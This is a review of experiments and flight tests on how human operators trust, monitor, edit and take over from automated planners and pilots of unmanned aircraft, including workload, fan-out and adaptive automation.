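When the planner's priorities differ from the operator's, changing the weights on the planner's goals should take less work than forcing tasks into each schedule, because the change affects every plan that follows. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, with 30 people in three groups of ten. One group had a fixed objective function. The other two could choose among five goals: covering area, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One of these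 two groups could select only one goal at a time, and the other could select any combination.

Selected goals had a weight of 1 and unselected goals a weight of 0.05, except that destroying targets had a weight of 0 when unselected, so that the planner would never schedule an attack the operator had not asked for. Suppose one plan tracks every known target but completes only half of the search tasks, and another completes every search task but tracks only half of the targets. If the planner adds the weighted values, and the operator can select only one goal and chooses tracking, the first plan scores 1.025 and the second 0.55. If she chooses searching instead, the scores are reversed. If she can select both goals, each plan scores 1.5, and a third plan that did reasonably well on both could score higher.

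Each participant flew two 20-minute missions, one with the same instructions throughout and one in which the instructions changed every five minutes, for example from covering ground without attacking anything to tracking targets closely.

The three groups did not differ significantly in area searched, targets found, tracking or hostile targets destroyed over whole missions, though with ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. People who could combine goals did better on some measures of awareness. They answered the command centre's questions more accurately than the single-goal group and were better than the fixed-formula group at relabelling unknown targets after new intelligence arrived. They also answered some chat messages faster than the fixed-formula group, so the extra control did not seem to overload them.

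Selecting one goal at a time worked well when the instructions named one clear priority. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the priority was to find targets, the single-goal group found more targets than either of the other groups. Over whole missions, though, they had to change the goal an average of 28.3 times, compared with 12.4 for people who could combine goals.

Three operators destroyed a hostile target when their instructions forbade it, and all three were in the single-goal group. Clare and colleagues suspect that the group's frequent switching gave people more chances to make mistakes. That may be right, but three cases are weak evidence. With three groups of ten, chance alone would put all three operators in the same group about 9 per cent of the time.

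People who could combine goals rated their own performance and confidence highest, although their missions were no better by the main measures. Their ratings may have reflected their improved understanding of the situation, or they may have felt more effective because they had more to adjust. In the second case, letting operators change the weights could make them overconfident in a plan because they had helped to shape it.

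### What the best missions had in common

Clare later analysed the 60 missions from this experiment minute by minute. At the start, operators tried to force a task into 17 per cent of the schedules the planner proposed. After about five minutes this rose to roughly 33 per cent and stayed there. These figures include any attempts the planner rejected. Operators may have edited more because they had learned what the planner got wrong. They also had more time, since they were busy about 60 per cent of the time at the start but only 30 per cent at the end.

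He then sorted the missions by area covered and compared the 11 best with the 26 worst. In the best missions, operators asked for new schedules more often, spent less time evaluating each one and created more search tasks. They were not significantly busier. They also rated themselves less satisfied with the planner's schedules.

More frequent replanning was associated with good missions in this experiment, and rapid replanning with poor ones in 2010. The time each replan takes may explain much of the difference. At the 6.5 seconds per schedule in Clare's model, replanning twice a minute takes about 22 per cent of an operator's time. At 20 seconds per schedule, it would take 67 per cent, leaving a third for other tasks such as identifying targets and answering messages. In 2010, the operators who replanned rapidly were also going against the prompts, while in the later experiment the software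 followed the five-per-cent rule instead of a fixed timetable.

Clare uses these ratings as a proxy for trust, reasoning that an operator trusts a planner partly because it serves her goals. But an operator may be dissatisfied with a planner's searching and still trust it completely to bring the vehicles home before they run out of fuel. Operators also gave the ratings after each mission, so the editing may have influenced the ratings rather than the reverse. Someone who tries to force many tasks into the schedule will see many of them drop back out, and will probably like the planner less by the end.

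The result also changed when Clare ranked the same missions by targets found: none of the actions he compared distinguished the best missions from the worst. This is surprising, because human guidance had improved that measure most in the 2012 comparison. Each mission had only ten moving targets, so luck may have influenced the count too much. The 60 missions also came from only 30 people, so a few energetic operators could appear twice among the best.

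### Lowering trust on purpose

If the best operators were the less trusting ones, lowering trust might improve the others. Clare's model, in which the ideal operator was fairly distrustful, predicted this improvement. To test it, he divided his 48 participants into three groups. After a tutorial on the simulator, two of the groups each read six genuine comments about the planner. One group's comments came from earlier participants who had liked the planner and called it fast, intuitive and smart. The other group's came from people who had disagreed with its plans, thought it made poor decisions and wished they could assign tasks by hand. The third group read no comments.

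As intended, people who had read praise for the planner trusted it more before the missions. They rated their trust 13.8 per cent higher than those who had read nothing and 20.7 per cent higher than those who had read criticism. The gap lasted through the missions, but the groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire at the end. Those who had read criticism did not trust the planner significantly less than those who had read nothing.

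The model had predicted that people would cover 68.6 per cent of the area after criticism, 62.7 per cent after reading nothing and 60.3 per cent after praise. In the experiment, the three groups did not differ significantly in the area they covered.

Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015), in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, report that gamers primed for lower trust performed 10 per cent better than gamers primed for higher trust. Clare classed 18 participants as gamers because they played computer or video games at least weekly. Compared with the other participants, gamers tended to trust the planner more and took less time over each new schedule. They also seemed to create fewer search tasks, though that link was only marginally significant. The paper concludes that gamers are prone to overtrust automation and that priming during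 training might correct this.

That conclusion rests on only five gamers who had read criticism and six who had read praise, so one unusually good or bad operator could change the result a lot. Clare looked closely at gamers partly because gaming had turned out to predict how busy people were, and partly because gamers happened to be unevenly distributed across another condition of the experiment. The comparison also cannot show which passage made the difference. In the full sample, praise raised trust and criticism barely changed it, so it may be that praise made some gamers too passive and criticism helped no one.

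The group that read criticism also made serious mistakes more often. Its operators destroyed a friendly target or attacked when the rules forbade it in 11 of their 32 missions, compared with 3 of the other 64. Each person flew twice, so as few as six people could account for all 11. Clare considered frustration as a cause but thought it more likely that these operators had less attention to spare, since they answered two of the command centre's questions more slowly than the group that had read praise. An operator who distrusts the planner may search better because she intervenes more, but intervening may also distract her from an order not to fire.

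Clare also tried to make operators less satisfied during the mission. A graph on the screen compared the area they had covered with a reference line, which they believed showed the average of earlier users. For half of the participants the line came from weak missions and ended at 53.2 per cent, and for the others it came from the best missions and ended at 76.6 per cent. He expected people below the high line to trust the planner less and steer it more. Instead, they could not see how to improve, became frustrated and lost confidence. One wrote that the graph "made me feel bad about myself". Their trust ratings, their interventions and the area they covered did not differ significantly from those of the other half.

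### Why distrust suited this planner

When lower trust did help, it was probably because the planner planned only a short way ahead, which extra search tasks could correct. Earlier work had shown that a search algorithm that used information about the whole area could also improve on the vehicles' performance alone. If the planner planned twenty waypoints ahead, the same search task might pull a vehicle away from a better route. Lower trust would also help less with tracking, which people had failed to improve even when they worked well with the planner.

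Whether training should raise or lower trust in the planner depends on how much people trust it to begin with. The five participants with military experience averaged 0.8 on a trust questionnaire that ran from −28 to 44, while the other 43 averaged 14.3. The difference was only marginally significant, and five people are too few to tell us much about the armed forces. But if professional operators start out more sceptical than students who play video games, criticism of the planner could push them towards rejecting good plans.

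Telling an operator only that the planner makes poor decisions gives her as much reason to doubt its fuel calculations, which were sound, as its searching, which was flawed. Lee and See's idea of specificity suggests telling her instead that the vehicles look only four waypoints ahead and that she should add search tasks in distant areas. She might then add more search tasks without second-guessing the rest of the plan. Clare's experiment had no group that received such specific advice.

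### Whether the chance to edit makes people accept

The experiment on changeable weights offers some evidence on whether people accept a planner more readily when they can change what it produces, because it randomly assigned who could change the weights. People with the most control felt more confident, but they were not significantly more satisfied with the planner's schedules than people with a fixed formula. The test was limited to comparing more editing with less, since even the fixed-formula group could force tasks into a schedule and add search tasks. Clare and colleagues did not report how often each group accepted a plan unchanged.

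In a smaller study they review, by Forest and colleagues, six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft in advance, with up to 15 minutes for each plan. These participants did trust the planner's solutions more when they could adjust the weights. However, their instructions set two goals, high target value and short mission time, and the plans that best met those goals came from a version in which they could not adjust the weights. Participants later explained that they had also applied their own limits on risk, so the plans they made with control over the weights may have scored worse because they were pursuing something the experimenters' formula left out.

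Editing can also show people where a planner falls short. One participant in Clare's priming experiment trusted the planner more after seeing its assignments follow the priorities they had set. Others lost trust when it failed to assign a task, and 35 per cent of all participants wrote that they wanted to assign tasks to particular vehicles. In the experiment on weights, a participant who could combine goals freely still complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." There might have been a good reason for the planner's choices, such as a vehicle running low on fuel, but the operator saw only that it had not done what they wanted.

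Letting operators edit plans can raise the acceptance rate without improving their opinion of the planner, because they can change what they dislike before accepting. Suppose an operator sees ten plans and dislikes one task in each of three. She would accept seven plans if she could only accept or reject them, but all ten if she could first move the tasks she disliked.

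## Experiments on monitoring the aircraft and taking manual control

After accepting a plan, an operator has to decide how long to watch the aircraft carry it out. Her monitoring time runs from when she gives the command until her attention leaves that aircraft. If she looks away too soon, she may not discover a fault until her only option is to take manual control, but if she watches for too long, she neglects the other aircraft.

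### Recording monitoring time

An experimenter can track an operator's attention with an eye tracker, the position of the cursor, or a log of which aircraft is selected. These methods can give different times for when the operator stops watching an aircraft. Suppose she accepts a plan for aircraft A. Her eyes leave A after 9 seconds, her cursor leaves it after 14, and she selects aircraft B after 31. The eye tracker comes closest to measuring attention, although people can look at a symbol while thinking about something else. The selection log needs no extra equipment, but A may stay selected long after she has stopped watching it. She may also glance at a clock and back, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand how long she must look away before she counts as having stopped watching.

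Interruptions cause a less obvious error. If an alarm on aircraft B draws an operator away from aircraft A after 8 seconds, the experimenter knows only that she would have watched A for at least 8 seconds. Counting this as a complete watch makes operators on busy missions look less watchful than they are. Survival analysis would handle these incomplete times, as it does in medical trials for patients who are still alive when the trial ends.

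### Neglect time and the number of aircraft

Neglect time is how long an operator can leave an aircraft alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. It depends on the aircraft, its automation and its task, whereas monitoring time depends on what the operator chooses to do. If an aircraft has a neglect time of two minutes, the operator may still spend 20 seconds of that time watching it, or may ignore it for five minutes.

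Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied robot teams in the early 2000s, used neglect time to estimate how many machines one person can handle, a number they called fan-out:

N = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long an aircraft can fly alone, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to prepare it to fly alone again. If NT is 120 seconds and IT is 30 seconds, the operator can handle N = 120/30 + 1 = 5 aircraft, because while one flies alone she can attend to four others for 30 seconds each.

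The formula leaves out monitoring. If the operator also watches each aircraft for 20 seconds after every command, each one takes up 50 seconds of her time in its 150-second cycle, so she can handle only three.

Even without monitoring, five aircraft is an upper limit. The operator could handle five only if they needed her one at a time, but two may need her at once. She would also be busy all the time, and in Clare's model performance suffers once an operator is busy more than 70 per cent of the time. That limit reduces five aircraft to three and a half, so in practice to three.

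In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) tested how many drones experienced military operators could handle in a simulated control room. They concluded that one person could supervise up to 15 drones when only monitoring their systems for faults, but could control no more than three.

Five reservists took part in the health-monitoring study. At first they compared numbers on a screen with a paper checklist, and monitoring five drones this way exhausted them in less than an hour. Porat and colleagues then improved the display in stages. Once it marked abnormal values and showed every drone at once, operators detected most faults within about 5 seconds. With a further simplified display, they could supervise 15 to 17 drones, though with one version they felt they were losing control when the seventeenth was added. When graphs let them trace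 the cause of each fault, they managed only ten drones because each fault took longer. The same five people tested all the displays, at least a month apart, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

To test control, Porat and colleagues had ten operators use three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended. The other three completed them with some success.

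In a later study, single operators had tools that could, for example, make a camera revisit a list of points automatically. With three drones, they missed 3 per cent of the vehicles entering or leaving a building, compared with 1 per cent for teams of three without the tools. With four drones, some single operators watched three video feeds or fewer. The limit of three therefore comes from operators who had extra tools and a different mission, which may have been easier than guarding a building and scanning a shoreline at the same time.

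Neglect time explains much of the gap between 15 and three. A healthy engine needs little attention, but a suspect can leave a building at any moment, so an operator can't safely look away from video of the building for long. Automation can extend neglect time. In another of these experiments, operators followed a vehicle with either one drone or a linked pair in which the second drone positioned itself relative to the first. They kept the vehicle locked in view for 42 per cent of the time with the pair and 31 per cent with one drone.

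Porat and colleagues also cite earlier estimates that one operator can control four or five vehicles or supervise up to 12. Those estimates assume that automation handles stable flight and navigation, leaving the operator to manage the mission and the sensors. An operator who has to steer one aircraft manually loses most of that capacity.

### Missed faults and false alarms

Faulty automation can make operators watch more closely, but the effect depends on the kind of fault. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots each fly a simulated drone to a series of targets and report on them. On the way, the pilots looked for small camouflaged targets and checked gauges for ten system failures.

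Wickens and colleagues gave one group of pilots no help with the gauges, while three other groups heard an alert. The alert was perfect for the first of these groups. For the second, it raised three false alarms and missed one failure, and for the third, it missed three failures and raised one false alarm. The pilots were told whether to expect mainly misses or mainly false alarms. The researchers measured the share of gaze on each part of the display, which is related to monitoring time but isn't measured from a command.

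| | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze on gauges (quiet periods) | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Gaze on camera image (quiet periods) | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Camouflaged targets found (quiet periods) | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| First look at gauges (busy periods) | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected (busy periods) | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

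Pilots whose alert missed failures looked at the gauges more than pilots who had no alert. They also looked less at the camera image and seemed to find fewer camouflaged targets, although that difference was only marginally significant. When the alert sounded, they looked at the gauges as quickly as pilots with a perfect alert. Pilots who had many false alarms took about four times as long to turn to the gauges.

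When the pilots were busy, they caught fewer failures with either imperfect alert than with none. They caught 92 per cent with no alert, but only 42 per cent with one alert and 58 per cent with the other, both of which were right about 60 per cent of the time. In quiet periods, every group caught every failure. The pilots may have come to depend on the alert when they were busy, even though they knew it was imperfect.

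The groups had only about ten pilots each, and some of the times are hard to reconcile. Pilots with no alert took an average of 19 seconds to look at the gauges during busy periods but only 11.5 seconds to respond to a failure. Since pilots have to look at a gauge before they can respond to it, the two averages must cover different sets of failures. This weakens another conclusion by Wickens and colleagues, who compared response times with first-look times to infer that pilots with many false alarms spent an extra 7.5 seconds checking whether each alert was real.

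Two earlier drone simulations by Dixon and Wickens, published in 2006, had suggested the same pattern from performance data alone. More misses hurt the pilots' performance on other tasks, and more false alarms hurt their response to failures. The 2005 experiment added eye tracking, which showed where the pilots directed their attention.

If an automated planner does not alert operators when a route goes wrong, they have a reason to keep watching every aircraft after accepting a plan. Repeated alerts about new plans that turn out to be no better give operators a reason to respond slowly to the next alert, even though it may be important.

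### Why long watching need not mean distrust

The pilots with many misses watched the gauges because they could not count on the alert, so in that experiment more watching reflected doubt about the automation. In other settings, people look at something because they rely on it. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, showed 33 people videos of an automated ground vehicle on a supply run with a drone scouting ahead. Participants' estimates of how much they relied on the drone's view closely matched the share of time they spent looking at it, so it would have been wrong to interpret long looks at the drone's video as distrust.

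Workload also changes where people look. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) tracked the gaze of people working with an automated pilot in a simulated aircraft (*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*). Participants looked at the control station more when they had more ships to identify. They looked at it just as much when the automated pilot avoided dangerous ships by itself as when they had to steer around them. The station showed the ships as well as the aircraft's route, so participants may have been doing their own work rather than checking the pilot.

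Like verification, monitoring an aircraft for a long time may reflect standing orders or a quiet shift rather than doubt. An operator who looks away after 3 seconds may trust the planner completely, or may be responding to a fault on another aircraft.

Recording what the operator looks at would help separate these explanations. An operator who spends 40 seconds comparing an aircraft's track with the plan is probably checking the automation, while one who spends 40 seconds watching the camera image may just be waiting for a photograph. The experimenter could also change the planner's reliability while keeping the other tasks the same. If monitoring time rises only when the planner gets worse, distrust becomes a more plausible cause.

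### Paying points to take over a drone

In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) asked 400 participants, recruited online, to either let a simulated drone choose between two locations or send it to one themselves. Participants earned points for a successful mission and lost points for taking control (three in the paper's example). They could see this deduction before they decided, whereas relative expected loss leaves out the burden that manual control places on the operator.

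The three-point deduction for taking control could be large. Suppose location A offers 4 certain points, and the drone is heading for B, which offers 8 points with a 66 per cent chance of success. Leaving it alone earns an average of 5.3 points, while redirecting it to A earns 4 − 3 = 1. A participant who takes over anyway either accepts a lower average score to avoid the risk or thinks the drone's chances at B are much lower than 66 per cent.

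The drones were scripted programs that differed in capability and attitude to risk. The more capable ones succeeded in all missions in clear weather and 66 per cent of those in thunderstorms. The less capable ones succeeded in 66 per cent of missions in clear weather and none in thunderstorms. Some drones preferred riskier locations with more targets, and others preferred safer ones. Participants watched five search missions and saw their results. They then made the same kind of decision about mapping and firefighting, without seeing the results.

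After each mission, participants rated the drone's ability, its willingness to take risks, and their overall trust in it. Xie and colleagues used the ratings of the 200 people who believed they were working with a robot to model whether participants would take over or leave the drone in control. They do not report how often participants took over, but their equation gives the probability that an average participant would. The following table uses the average ratings for cautious and risk-taking drones, and an ability rating of 50 out of 100.

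| Participant's preference | Chance of taking over a drone that seems cautious | Chance of taking over a drone that seems to take risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safer location | 25% | 34% |
| Riskier location | 40% | 28% |

People were more likely to take over when the drone's priorities seemed to differ from their own. Their beliefs about its ability had a smaller effect. For a participant who preferred safety and a drone that seemed cautious, lowering the ability rating from 52 (the average for the more capable drone) to 29 (the average for the less capable one) raises the chance of a takeover only from 25 to 29 per cent. Overall trust alone predicted the decisions much less well than a model that also included ability, intention and the participant's own preference.

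The other 200 participants believed that another person was choosing the locations. They reported more trust than those who thought a robot was choosing, but they did not take over significantly less often.

One weakness is that participants gave their ratings after deciding. If the model paired each decision with the ratings that followed it, some people may have rated a drone as less able or too risky because they had just taken over from it. Participants who took over only chose a destination and did not have to fly the drone, so the experiment shows when people pay to replace a decision, which is less demanding than full manual control.

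The finding about intention probably applies to mission planners too. An operator may believe that a planner finds routes flawlessly and still override it because she thinks it gives more weight to finishing quickly than she would.

Andersson and Othman studied another reason for taking over, conflicting information. In half the cases, the scouting drone's view disagreed with the ground vehicle's sensors. Participants were more likely to take over in these cases but did not take significantly longer to decide. Because the drone flew ahead, its view could be out of date by the time the vehicle arrived, so a quick takeover was not necessarily correct.

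### Trust ratings and the use of automation

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found no sign that people who reported more trust left the automation on for longer. That link would be expected if trust governs takeovers. The study, published as the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory's technical report 2026-01, tested 17 US Army aviators on desktop aviation tasks instead of drones. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, handling radio calls, system monitoring, target tracking and resource management at the same time. They could switch on automation for any of these tasks, or accept a prompt to do so when their performance dropped.

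The kind of task predicted how long the aviators used the automation, but their general tendency to trust technology and their trust ratings after each trial did not. Aviators switched on automation unprompted for resource management in 87 per cent of trials and for tracking in 75 per cent, but for radio calls and system monitoring in about 36 per cent. They may have wanted most help with the tasks that needed constant adjustment. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher.

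With only 17 aviators, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between general trust and use of the automation. Even if the correlation had been exactly zero in this group, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.48. Use also did not differ detectably between automation that was 70 per cent reliable and automation that was 90 per cent reliable, but the aviators may not have had time to notice the difference in reliability in five-minute trials.

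Aviators who used the automation more scored higher, by about one point for every 10 per cent more time, but they did not report less workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation even when it was working well. The researchers recorded eye movements but did not analyse them for this report, so they have not tested this explanation. Alternatively, aviators may have switched on the automation because they were already busy. It could then have reduced their workload without making the automated periods look easier than the rest.

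Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, found a similar pattern in a simulation with several drones. The level of automation changed how much people relied on it but not their workload, while more frequent extra tasks raised both workload and distress. Designers who add automation so that operators can handle more aircraft should therefore check that it reduces the operators' workload.

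### An automated pilot that failed without warning

Agbeyibor and colleagues' participants were also supposed to take over if the automated pilot went wrong. They sat in a mock cabin and played an intelligence analyst on board, so unlike drone operators, they were inside the simulated aircraft they were trying to protect. Most were young adults with no flight experience. They had to identify ships off a coast while keeping the aircraft out of range of enemy weapons.

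In one mode, the automated pilot flew a fixed search pattern, and the analyst had to set new waypoints to avoid enemy ships. In the other, the automated pilot steered around the ships itself, using a route-finding algorithm and mathematical limits on how close it could get. The second mode reduced damage when there were many ships, but missions took longer.

Sometimes there were so many ships that the software could not find a safe course, and it flew the aircraft on into enemy range without warning. Five damage scores came from such failures, when the analyst did not reroute the aircraft in time. Agbeyibor and colleagues attribute this to overreliance. But they do not report how often participants noticed a failure and prevented the damage, so the results don't show how likely people were to miss one. The failures also happened when participants had the most ships to identify, so some may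 have been too busy.

Participants seemed less aware of the situation when the automated pilot avoided ships for them. In the busy missions, 44.4 per cent passed a question about what was happening, compared with 70.3 per cent when they had to avoid the ships themselves. The difference may be misleading, because the paper's example questions differ between the two modes. One was how many red targets had appeared. The other, which may have been harder, was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships.

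*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, a longer paper by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, covers two more modes. It probably describes the same experiment, since the participants' gender breakdown matches, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. In one of the extra modes, the pilot could refuse a waypoint that the analyst requested. Participants found this mode the most frustrating and clicked the most waypoints in it, although the differences in clicks were only marginally significant. Some of the extra clicks may have been repeated requests after a refusal, so a count of attempted overrides can rise because the automation refuses them.

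In the other extra mode, the analyst could ask for a better search pattern and then accept or reject the pilot's proposal. Awareness in busy missions was highest in this mode. Reviewing proposals may have kept participants informed, as Roth and Schulte suspected when their helicopter pilots lost track of drones after receiving ready-made solutions. The evidence is weak because each mission again had only one awareness question.

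### What manual control costs

Manual control takes effort and can draw the operator's attention away from the vehicle's task. In another study, Porat and colleagues had soldiers drive a slow ground robot along a border fence, either with a second person watching for hazards or alone, doing both jobs. Operators working alone took 9 seconds to spot a hazard on the fence instead of 3, and missed 5 per cent of hazards instead of 2. They also missed twice as many obstacles in the robot's path. However, only three people worked alone, and a ground robot needs more steering than most drones.

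When an operator has several aircraft, taking manual control of one also worsens the performance of the others. The operator in the earlier example has five aircraft, each needing her for 30 seconds and then flying alone for 120. Suppose that when aircraft A is due for attention, she instead takes manual control of it for four minutes. When she finishes, the other four are overdue by 120, 150, 180 and 210 seconds, a total of 11 minutes of poor performance. An experiment that measured only how well she flew A would miss the effect on the other four.

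To take over, the operator also needs to know where the aircraft is, what it was meant to be doing and why the automation stopped working. She may have lost track of the flight while the automation was flying, and an urgent problem leaves her little time to catch up. In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine drone pilots about interventions in real flights. When the system had prompted the intervention, for example after a sensor failed, pilots often described trying to identify the cause while choosing what to do. Takeover times that stop when the operator first touches the controls leave out this diagnosis.

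Handing control back to the automation also takes effort. The aircraft has moved and used fuel, so the old plan may no longer fit. If it doesn't, the planner has to calculate a new one and the operator has to check it. In the simplest Georgia Tech mode, an override replaced only the next waypoint and the automated pilot kept flying, so returning control was easy. An operator may put off returning control if it takes several steps.

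In the Army study, automation stayed in use for more of the trial when aviators switched it on themselves than when they accepted a prompt. Ranes and colleagues see this as a sign that people rely more on automation they have chosen. But a prompt appeared only after performance had dropped, so prompted automation may have started later and had less time left to run. Measuring how long each period of automation lasted, and how long operators took to return control afterwards, would separate these explanations.

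### Automation that adapts to workload

If operators can handle fewer aircraft when they are busy, the automation could take over more of the work at those times and give it back later, an approach called adaptive automation. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020) proposes a system that estimates workload from brain activity and eye movements. When the estimate crosses a limit, the system would change the level of automation, the timing of tasks or the display.

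Planke and colleagues tested the measurement with five aerospace students, who controlled several simulated drones looking for wildfires in a 30-minute mission that became harder in stages. A combination of the brain and eye measures had an average correlation of 0.73 with an index of the tasks participants were doing. This is promising for such a small group, but the software could calculate the index from the mission data without sensors. The sensors would be worth having if they could identify which operators were struggling when all had the same tasks. The researchers propose the adaptation but do not report a test of it.

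Wilson and Russell, whose work Porat and colleagues review, tested adaptation and found more potential benefit in adjusting automation and difficulty to each operator than in using limits based on a group's average performance. This makes sense if people become overloaded at different points, because a limit that suits the average operator would help some people too late and take work from others who could manage it.

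The prompts in the Army study were a simple form of adaptive automation, since they appeared when an aviator's performance dropped and the aviator decided whether to accept them. Aviators accepted them more often under high workload, which suggests that the prompts came at useful times. However, the study had no group without prompts, so it can't show whether they improved performance.

Adaptation can also create problems. Suppose automation takes over a task when an operator is busy 80 per cent of the time and returns it when she is busy less than 65 per cent of the time. If the task makes up 20 percentage points of her workload, removing it leaves her at 60 per cent, so the software immediately gives it back and she returns to 80. The lower limit would have to be under 60 per cent to stop this cycle. Even then, she would need to know which tasks were hers at any moment.

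Calhoun and colleagues, also reviewed by Porat and colleagues, found that when automation both assigned sensor tasks to drones and planned their routes, people performed better if the level of automation was the same for both jobs. This was apparently because they were less likely to lose track of what the automation was doing. An adaptive system that changed the level for only one of two closely linked jobs could cause the same confusion when the operator is busiest.

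In a separate study, Calhoun and colleagues let pilots choose among four control modes, from manual flight to ready-made sets of actions. The pilots wanted more flexibility, including combining modes within one task. Letting the operator choose avoids surprise changes but gives her another decision to make when she is busy. To test whether automatic timing is worth the risk of confusion, an experimenter could compare three groups with the same total amount of automation: one that receives it when workload rises, one that receives it at random times, and one that chooses when to use it.

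## Evidence from flight tests and accident investigations

A test pilot who takes over too late can lose the aircraft. This danger may change how ready people are to intervene compared with a simulator, and it stops experimenters from planting faults as freely as they do in a laboratory. Evidence from real flights therefore comes from less controlled sources: a study of an aircraft with a safety pilot on board, announcements about military drones, and crash investigations.

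### A hand over the disengage switch

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a two-seat light aeroplane that can fly with or without a pilot on board. The Canadian company Ribbit had equipped it with software to taxi, take off, follow a route and land. A safety pilot on board could disengage the software and fly with stick and rudder, and a remote pilot could take manual control from a ground station. The tests ran from 2021 to 2023 and covered about 200 hours of taxiing and flying, in summer and winter and in strong crosswinds.

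Two test pilots and three test engineers later reviewed cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs from their own tests. They estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the software at each moment and how much trust they had needed to let it continue. Wang and colleagues call the second quantity the trust threshold, and in their model a person intervenes when the threshold rises above trust. Lee and Moray's rule compares trust with self-confidence, but the trust threshold also changes with risk and workload.

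The threshold was very low during taxi, when the aircraft moved slowly along fixed routes. Even so, the test pilot sometimes taxied manually. The software accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot, and the pilot could get impatient with it when the test was about something other than taxiing. The engineers thought the system was performing as it should because they compared it with its design, while the pilot compared it with how people drive. A researcher would have been wrong to count manual taxiing as a sign that the pilot thought the software unsafe.

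During take-off the threshold rose with the aircraft's speed. The crew had to watch the engine, the centreline and the remaining runway, and they felt the vibration. The pilot kept a hand over the disengage switch until the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure. Just after lift-off, when the software changed from runway rules to climb rules, any sudden nose-down movement alarmed pilots, even if it was safe. A log of disengagements would show this wariness only if the pilot pressed the switch.

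Once the aircraft was established in flight, the threshold fell and trust slowly grew, except in tests that shook the aircraft at increasing frequencies to measure its response. In those tests, pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew that the software had finer control and it always flew more smoothly and precisely than the test pilot. Lee and See's view of trust as fundamentally an emotional response might explain this preference, which a comparison of capabilities can't.

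The threshold was highest during landing, when the aircraft has to lose energy while following a precise path, and dropped again once the aircraft left the runway.

The trust curves are much weaker evidence than the behaviour on the videos. Participants inferred trust only after the flights, when they knew how each one had ended. They based it partly on the number and timing of disengagements, so the curves can't show that low trust led to disengagements. Most of the paper's authors work for Ribbit, which developed the software, and the paper includes sample curves but no count of interventions in each phase.

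Still, the study plausibly suggests that people's readiness to intervene can change within seconds while their opinion of the automation stays much the same. A drone operator on the ground would feel no vibration and face no personal danger, so her readiness to intervene might increase less during take-off and landing. The crews had also planned every test in advance, so they were deciding whether to let software carry out an existing plan, which is closer to monitoring than to accepting a new proposal.

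### Drones that fly with fighters

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Public accounts of their tests rely mostly on the manufacturers' descriptions of what operators can command. General Atomics says an operator at a ground console sent mission-level commands to its YFQ-42A for more than four hours (Taylor, *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*). The February 2026 flight used mission software from Collins Aerospace.

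In April 2026, airmen from the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit flew a series of sorties with Anduril's YFQ-44A. According to the company's account in Military Times' *Air Force unit executes test of Anduril's semiautonomous combat drone*, they used a rugged laptop to upload mission plans, start the automatic taxi and take-off, and give the aircraft tasks in flight. Anduril had said the previous October that no operator was flying the aircraft behind the scenes with a stick and throttle. An operator would presumably override such an aircraft by sending it another command instead of steering it.

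In the Navy's planning demonstration in September 2026, software also flew the aircraft. Ceder (2026) reports that staff at the Point Mugu range in California wrote a mission plan specifying what an MQ-20 Avenger, a drone standing in for future aircraft, should do and when. They sent the plan to the aircraft and watched it carry out the instructions. Because people wrote the plan, the demonstration provides little evidence about whether operators accept plans written by software. The programme manager, Captain Todd Keith, was stating an expectation rather than a measured result when he said that the new link between planning and execution "can reduce the burden on our operators".

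In War on the Rocks, a test pilot who flew with the combat drones' shared autonomy software describes an override. On its first live flight in one of these aircraft, the software had to hold an altitude and airspeed and choose which way to turn to stay inside a defined area. It made a turn the pilot considered inappropriate. The pilot then commanded a pre-planned heading to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a possible mid-air collision.

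The pilot argues more broadly that operators will have to get used to behaviour that is "both correct and unexpected". Crews have traditionally treated a surprise as a malfunction, which makes sense when software follows fixed rules. But software that searches for its own solutions may find a good one that nobody anticipated. If one corner of a patrol area became unavailable, for example, a person might follow the new boundary, while the software might cut across the corner to cover more ground. An operator who overrides every surprise would reject this route even if it were better, which would be disuse.

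Judging the software's unexpected behavior is difficult because the operator has to do it before she can see the outcome. In the test, the pilot had an expert on call and a safe heading ready, but a combat operator can't count on having either. The article proposes a manual that would classify tasks by how hard they are for the software, express the risk as a probability, and account for how much attention the operator can spare.

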